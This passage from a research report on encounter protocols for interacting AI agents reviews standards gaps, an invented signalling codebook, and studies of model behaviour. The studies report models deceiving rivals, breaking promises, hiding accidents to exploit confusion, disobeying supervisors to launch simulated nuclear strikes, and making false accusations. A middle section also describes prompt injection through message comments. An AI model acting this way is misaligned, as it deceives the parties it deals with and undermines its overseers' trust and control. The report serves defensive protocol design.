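Four signals would be especially useful in an ambiguous contact: "I am not attacking", "stop, you are interfering", "I have lost control" and "I am calling a human". Existing standards have something close to each. An agent could declare a harmless purpose on the card that Guerreiro and colleagues propose. Meunier and Major also mention that an agent could add a signed statement of intent to a request, but their draft does not list or define any intents.

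A web server can tell an agent to stop interfering by sending code 429, the standard reply for too many requests. This works well for simple overload, but the server can send the code only in answer to a request, and the code doesn't distinguish temporary heavy traffic from damage to a database. A2A has a similar limit. The agent that receives work can reject a task or report on its progress, but it has no general way to start a conversation with the agent that contacted it.

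In A2A, "failed" means that a task has ended with an error, so it does not describe an agent that has lost control but may still be working. The agent's owner could withdraw its public key, and websites would stop accepting its signature once they had fetched the new list of keys. But the owner might also withdraw the key during routine maintenance, so websites cannot treat a withdrawn key as a warning.

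The signal A2A comes closest to providing is the one about calling a human. An agent can pause a task when it needs authorisation, such as a person's approval to delete something. If the client is itself an agent working for somebody else, it can pass the request on to them. The pause doesn't include a time by which the other side can expect an answer, and it applies only to an agreed task, not to two agents that have collided by accident.

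These gaps are common in agent protocols. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 protocols and found that most handle delivery and message formats well but offer little help when a message's meaning is unclear. In the paper's example, a human travel agent told to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield, but the protocols leave each developer to decide whether a software agent asks.

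The A2A specification also leaves a gap in how agents should handle silence. By default, a client that sends a message waits until the task finishes or pauses, however long that takes. For one kind of update, the specification recommends a timeout of 10 to 30 seconds, after which the sending agent may retry and eventually give up, but it doesn't say what either agent should then assume about the other. A client that repeats its request when it gets no reply adds to the load on a server that may be silent because it is overloaded, and the repeated requests can look like an attack.

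The A2A specification recommends that a server return the same error whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it, because different errors would help an intruder map the system. This leaves the caller unsure which is true, and the naval answering pennant exists to remove that kind of doubt. A vocabulary for encounters would have to help lost agents without revealing much to hostile ones.

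For repair, A2A encourages each owner to log suspicious requests and failed logins. The agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some of them, so the specification warns against relying on messages for critical information. After a dispute, the two owners could have different logs and no way to tell whose is complete.

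### Proposals that fill part of the gap

The closest thing to a shared record comes from nuclear licensing. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) adapted A2A for a reactor company's agents and the regulator's. Each side keeps its private files and signs whatever it chooses to add to a common record, which allows additions but no deletions. A person must make the decision at certain points. They based the design on 1,236 documents from American reactor reviews and built a working pilot.

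Two firms could keep an encounter log in the same way and still withhold their trade secrets. But the legal setting is very different. A company that wants a reactor licence knows in advance that it must deal with the regulator. A seller and an unknown price-comparison agent have no such relationship, and either side may prefer to have no shared record.

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* set out a broader proposal, drawing on a workshop the foundation held with the Brookings Institution in Paris. Its five areas for action are standard agent identifiers, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Identifiers and incident reports would support the first and last parts of an encounter protocol.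 Containment could limit the damage in between, but it is imposed on an agent from outside, whereas a signal might let the agent correct itself.

The credential that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose would help with identification, and Karson and Koh's incident channel would help with repair after a serious failure. None of these standards and proposals is a full encounter protocol, but they could supply much of one, because A2A allows developers to add extensions and the IETF draft lets an agent sign extra information. However, an A2A agent should normally ignore an extension it doesn't support, so a warning sent as an extension could go unread unless the receiver had adopted the same vocabulary.

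### An illustrative signal

The following invented example applies the idea of a shared codebook, taken from CUES, to the seller and unknown visitor from the start of the report. The codebook has five entries.

| Code | Meaning | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| **AG 1** | I am not attacking. My purpose has the number given here. | Acknowledges, and keeps watching what the sender does |
| **AG 2** | You are interfering with my system. Stop. | Stops its requests to that system and acknowledges |
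| **AG 3** | I own this agent and have lost control of it. | Blocks the agent and contacts the owner |
| **AG 4** | I have called a human, who will answer by the time given. | Does nothing irreversible before then |
| **AG 5** | I have received and understood your message. | Nothing further |

The seller's server can handle 100 requests a second, and regular customers send 60. At 14:00 a buyer's agent starts to compare prices for 4,000 parts and sends 50 requests a second. The server now receives 10 more requests a second than it can answer. After 20 seconds, 200 are waiting, and every customer's request takes two seconds longer than usual. The seller's program attaches this message to its next reply:

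```
code:         AG 2
encounter:    7731
from:         seller.example
to:           buyer.example
sent:         14:00:20
reply by:     14:00:30
new limit:    5 requests per second
if no reply:  block for 60 minutes
contact:      entry 1 on the seller's card
signature:    (made with the seller's key)
```

A second later, the buyer's agent stops and sends AG 5, then AG 1 with the number for price comparison. By then 210 requests are waiting, and the server clears them in about five seconds. The agent has already sent 1,050 of its 4,000 requests. It sends the other 2,950 at the new limit, which takes about ten minutes and does not affect the regular customers.

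An ordinary 429 reply would probably also have slowed a well-written agent. The longer message adds a deadline and states what will happen if the buyer's agent doesn't respond. The limit applies to the buyer rather than to one agent, so it also covers any other agents that use the buyer's address. Both firms keep the signed messages under number 7731, so neither can easily deny what it sent. The next day the seller's staff might offer the buyer a complete price file, which would make the requests unnecessary.

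### How the signal could fail

Suppose a thief has stolen the buyer's private key and is searching the seller's server for security flaws. The thief's program sends AG 1 with a valid signature. If the seller's program treats AG 1 as proof of good intentions, the signal has made the attack easier. If the seller's program later detects the attack and blocks the buyer's address, it also shuts out the buyer's own agents.

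The buyer can publish a new key and remove the stolen one without changing its address, but first it has to notice the theft. Websites that have stored the old key may keep accepting it for a while. Short expiry times don't help much, because the thief can keep signing new messages. The seller should therefore use the signature to decide whom to contact, and judge the requests by what they do. AG 2 remains useful here because requests that are overloading a server need to stop, whoever is sending them.

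The thief could do more damage with AG 3. If the same key signs both the agent's messages and the buyer's warnings, the thief can announce that the buyer has lost control of its agents and get them blocked everywhere. The buyer would need a second key, stored somewhere the agents cannot reach. The second key would also help if the buyer really did lose control, since the agent would still hold its own key and nobody should believe its assurances.

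Text in the message creates a different risk. If the codebook allowed comments, someone could write that the receiver must send its customer list before the block can end, and a language model might treat the comment as an instruction. Experiments would be needed to measure how often current models obey such text, but a designer can avoid much of the danger by having a simple program read the code and the numbers before the model sees anything. The program can save comments for a person to read.

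Fixed codes do not remove the risk completely. Names and contact addresses are also text, and AG 2 is an order that the receiver should obey. A competitor could send AG 2 to every agent the buyer runs and bring the buyer's business to a halt. AG 2 must therefore stop requests only to a system that the sender has shown it controls. This limit also means that a customer who sees an agent damaging somebody else's server can't use the code to stop it.

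In the last case, the agent's owner cannot be found. The buyer may have gone out of business and left the agent running, or the address on the agent's card may lead to a mailbox nobody reads. At 14:00:30 the seller's program has received no reply, so it blocks the agent for an hour, as it had warned. This protects the server without harming anything that belongs to the buyer, and the program would have treated an attacker the same way. The block is a better default than the patrol vessel had because it is easy to reverse.

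Blocking a silent agent can still hurt somebody. The agent might be ordering supplies for a hospital, and a program that cannot reach the hospital has no way to assess the harm from a delay. Blocking is also much less useful against a stray agent that is already running inside the seller's network, or one that returns from a new address each time. In those cases the seller would need a second contact, such as the cloud company whose computers run the agent, because that company can switch the agent off even if its owner never answers.

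## How AI agents behave when they meet other agents

An encounter protocol for AI agents can work only if the agents interpret signals sensibly and follow the rules. Researchers have partly tested whether language models do this, mostly in simulated international crises and in simple games where players can help or exploit each other.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early test. In each simulation, copies of one language model led eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated, most of them even from the calm start. The countries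 tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons.

Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, and a small change to their instructions may have been enough to reduce their escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the calm version with a small model that had little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think privately about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. The countries still escalated somewhat under both changes, and the study used one model and only ten runs per setting.

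### Newer models in a crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, even when it was losing badly.

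GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them and lost every one it played against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so differences between scenarios may explain part of the change. But testing this model only in encounters without deadlines would have badly misled a designer about how it behaves when time is short.

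Announcements were also less reliable when they mattered most. At low levels of escalation, Claude's action matched its announcement 84% of the time. At middle levels, it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. Years of honest signals in routine encounters might therefore be weak evidence of what an agent will do in a crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found more restraint. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use in under 2% of its answers.

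Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's games gave the models more chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried a 1% chance of nuclear use, about 27% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's models competed against a rival and could detect when they were losing, while models in the benchmark made a single recommendation.

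The 2024 finding holds for newer models in competitive games, though these models vary widely. Models may also disobey orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some disobeyed their supervisor and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

### Accidents that nobody explained

Payne's games also included something close to an ambiguous contact. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and told only that model about the change. Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

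The prompts invited models to consider telling the other side about an accident, and they could do so in the public statement they made each turn. No model told its rival that the escalation was unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion, for example by letting the rival think they were reckless. The rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch between Claude's words and actions to unreliability and did not consider a malfunction.

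A channel alone would not have fixed this, since the models had one and kept quiet. A protocol for agents would probably need to require a message after an accident, much as INCSEA made reports routine. Having a separate program send the message would be safer still, because the model may withhold it to gain an advantage.

Models can be more careful when the task allows it. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) includes a simulated group of five advisers who discuss a ship that sank for unknown reasons, killing everyone aboard. All five raised mechanical failure or an accident as possibilities and wanted more intelligence before deciding. Most ended up rating hostile intent as unlikely or somewhat unlikely. These advisers had no rival to beat and no time limit, and they could ask for evidence, which the nuclear benchmark did not list among its options. An agent's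 rules could likewise include "ask and wait" among the permitted moves.

### Messages, misread moves and broken promises

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether talking prevents attacks. Two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends at the first attack. An agent does best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by being attacked while passive, and both agents prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. Four models played 320 games in all.

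| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| **Two agents, no messages** | 65% |
| **Two agents, public messages** | 42.5% |
| **Three agents, no messages** | 81.3% |
| **Two agents who know there are ten rounds** | 100% |

Chupilkin attributes the drop from 65% to 42.5% to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing suggests that agents were already holding back more before they had read any messages. They could read each other's messages only from the second round, and nearly all the attacks came in the first, whether or not the agents could send messages. They may have expected to be able to talk, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made the situation seem friendlier. If the first explanation is right, just knowing that a protocol exists could calm an encounter.

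Messages had a clearer effect in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), which used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The program reversed 10% of all moves, so a player could not tell a hostile move from an error. Tit for tat gets stuck in retaliation under these conditions. Copies of one small model played 30-round games, with or without messages. Some had neutral instructions, some were told to be kind, and some were told to deceive.

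Without messages, neutral agents retaliated harshly. After both sides had defected, they went back to cooperating only 9% of the time. With messages, they did so 22% of the time, because an agent could announce that it wanted to start again. Neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, and deceptive agents broke 84%, often while sending reassuring messages.

In the two-player game, the victim of a deceiver can limit the damage by no longer cooperating with it. In a second game, four players shared a resource, and the victims could not exclude any one player. Allowing messages raised the earnings of a single deceiver among three kind agents from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round, while those of each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. A protocol that lets agents talk should therefore also let them refuse a particular partner, as a web server can by blocking an address.

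Other experiments have tested whether models keep their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the announced moves of every player in six simple games, then let each model choose its own move in private. On average, the models departed from their announced move 56.6% of the time. Their written reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. That may be because the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not promised anything themselves.

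*When Agents Lie* (2026) rules out that explanation by having agents write a private plan, make their own public promise and then act. In the games with the most deception, agents had already planned more than 90% of the broken promises in private. The two studies suggest that agents' promises are unreliable when breaking them has no consequences.

An honest agent may also give up a promise too easily. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models in simulated workplace chats where several people could give instructions. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to, including people with no right to release them from it. An explicit rule about who had that right corrected this. Similarly, a patrol drone that has agreed to stay 500 metres from a ship could abandon the agreement because a stranger sent a message cancelling it.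 The drone's software would need a rule specifying who can cancel the agreement, and would need to ignore cancellations from anyone else.

### Enforcing rules between agents

Two studies from 2026 compared ways of making agents follow rules when some of them tend to break them. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a simulated town in which agents can talk, work and vote, but also steal, hit each other and set fire to buildings. They ran 79 simulations, using only Grok agents because an earlier Grok town had been the most violent.

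When a shared rule blocked crimes before they took effect, no crimes occurred, and the system refused 341 attempts across 18 runs. Because the agents kept trying, this result reflects the rule more than the agents' behavior. Signing every action, so that others could prove who had done it, made no difference unless something used the record.

Punishment barely affected the agents who received it. In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A single agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Criminal agents also targeted those who had reported them. Victims' reports were confirmed 92% of the time when the signed record supported them, compared with 42% when they relied on witnesses alone.

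The last of the four studies divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. When that host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. No agents adapted; the victims kept filing reports without success, and none proposed removing the host's agents from the town. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same methods of cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

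Rival governments would be in a similar position to these organisations, since neither would let the other run the system. But two of the researchers designed the protocol behind the record, and all three designed its rules. The agents also had no means of attacking it, and one model's behaviour may not carry over to others. Blocking also needs a point through which every action must pass, which a platform has but two drones over open water do not.

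*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies enforcement that relies on agents to report each other. The agents competed to sell products on social media, attract users to a chatbot, and catch fish from a shared lake. Half of them were bad actors. Some of these were instructed to win at all costs, and others came from a model given extra training on bad advice and insecure code, none of it about these games.

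The simplest method removed any agent that another agent reported. Bad actors, including those whose training had never mentioned reporting, quickly learned to accuse their competitors falsely. In the marketing and chatbot games with these specially trained models, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, agents told only to win aggressively made so many false accusations that most of the population was removed within three rounds.

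Having a small model check each report helped in all 12 combinations of game and bad actor. Removing any agent that made a false report worked extremely well against agents instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. In one case, this rule did worse than removing agents at random.

The most dependable method gave every agent a reputation and penalized each further false report more heavily than the last. It ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. An agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. If true and false reports count equally, an agent that has made ten of each has a reputation of about 0.52. With escalating penalties and a penalty factor of three, its reputation is about 0.07, low enough that others can safely ignore it.

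This kind of reputation depends on an agent keeping its identity. If an owner moved its agent to a new web address, as the draft standard for signed requests allows, the agent's reputation would reset to the starting value of 2/3. Starting newcomers lower would close that loophole, but then nobody would listen when an honest newcomer reported a real attack.

### How far to trust the tests

Simulated crises reward dramatic action. All of Payne's games produced a winner, 86% of them by knockout, and some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A patrol vessel usually does its job best when nothing happens. A game that awarded points for uneventful patrols could make the same models look much more peaceful.

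Prompts also change the results substantially. In the nuclear benchmark, models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues don't call such differences bias, because some may reflect real strategy. Differences caused by language are harder to justify that way. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which they cite, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Two navies could therefore install the same model and get different behaviour because each writes its orders in its own language.

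*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for such effects before they publish. Its example keeps the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma the same and changes only how the prompt presents the players, the rules and the history. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) adds a measure of whether these small changes matter more when two models play each other than when one plays a fixed program. This is the right question for encounters, because each agent uses the other's reactions as evidence.

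Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but they named the countries after colours, which a current model would probably recognise as a game. A model that recognises a test might launch missiles because they are imaginary, or behave well because it expects to be graded. The agents that broke into an outside company in July 2026 were being evaluated, so a test setting does not guarantee good behaviour.

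Few of these studies include people, so it is hard to say whether the models are unusually aggressive. Payne cites one exception, a 2024 study in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

### Consistency, records and shared faults

A language model may not apply a rule the same way every time, unlike a simple program that looks up a code in a table. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and left the randomness setting fairly high, so an owner could reduce this variation. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most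 often.

This is another reason to have a simple program read the codes. The same program could enforce the bans on forbidden acts and leave the language model to handle whatever the rules don't cover.

Machines can also record every step, which would help two owners reconstruct an incident. Records of moves and messages are more useful here than a model's account of its reasons. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied their deceptive agents, a simple text classifier could not detect from the private reasoning whether an agent meant to keep its promise, but a classifier that used the model's internal activity could. However, that activity came from the moment the model was stating its move, and the agent had meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds studied, so the classifier may have detected the coming move rather than any plan to deceive.

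An owner can correct every copy of an agent at once, while a navy has to retrain its officers one by one. In an afternoon, an owner could send a whole fleet the 50 words that made Elbaum and Panter's model behave more calmly. But a fault also reaches every copy. Suppose each of 100 captains has a 1% chance of misreading a new signal. On average one will misread it, and the chance that all of them will is practically zero. If 100 vessels run the same software and there is a 1% chance that it misreads the signal, the average is still one, but either no vessel misreads it or all 100 do.

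Running the same software on both sides of an encounter could make it more or less likely to escalate. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games in different scenarios, so they show only that using identical models doesn't necessarily prevent escalation.

### The missing experiment

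None of these studies compared how agents handle the same ambiguous contact with and without an agreed encounter protocol. The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues comes closest, because it includes errors, messages and deceptive partners. But its agents wrote free-form messages, with no shared code for what a message meant or how to answer it. Their moves were also labelled "cooperate" or "defect", so an agent only had to guess whether a move was intended, whereas a radar track or a burst of web requests has no such label.

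A better test could use the patrol vessel and the web server from earlier in the report. Each agent would face the same approaches under three conditions: no messages, free messages, and a short codebook with fixed replies and deadlines. The test would also vary each agent's partner.

| Partner | Good response | What a mistake would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, sends the right code** | Acknowledge and keep watching | The agent does not trust or understand the code |
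| **Harmless, cannot reply** | Try another channel, then take a reversible step | The code has made silence look hostile |
| **Hostile, silent** | Protect itself within the rules | Waiting for a reply gives attackers an opening |
| **Hostile, fakes the code** | Judge the partner by what it does | The code has made deception easier |

Researchers would count false alarms and missed attacks separately, because a protocol could reduce one and increase the other. They would also keep a separate count of false alarms against harmless partners that cannot reply, because these could increase even if the average fell.

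The test would need more runs than most of these studies had. Detecting a fall in false alarms from 30% to 20% by the usual statistical standards would require about 290 independent encounters in each condition. Repeating one scenario 290 times would not be enough, because the answers would all reflect that scenario's peculiarities. The test would also need several models, encounters between different models, and prompts in more than one language. A simple program that follows the threshold rule should face the same encounters, since there is little point in using a language model that does worse than the program. Naval officers or network defenders should also face at least a sample of them.

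A smaller version could start from Payne's game, whose code is public. It would keep the accidents and add a rule that players must report each one in a fixed form. In half the games a separate program would send the report, and in the other half the model would decide whether to send it. Comparing the two would show how often models break the rule and whether rivals believe truthful reports, especially once some players have learned to report accidents that never happened.
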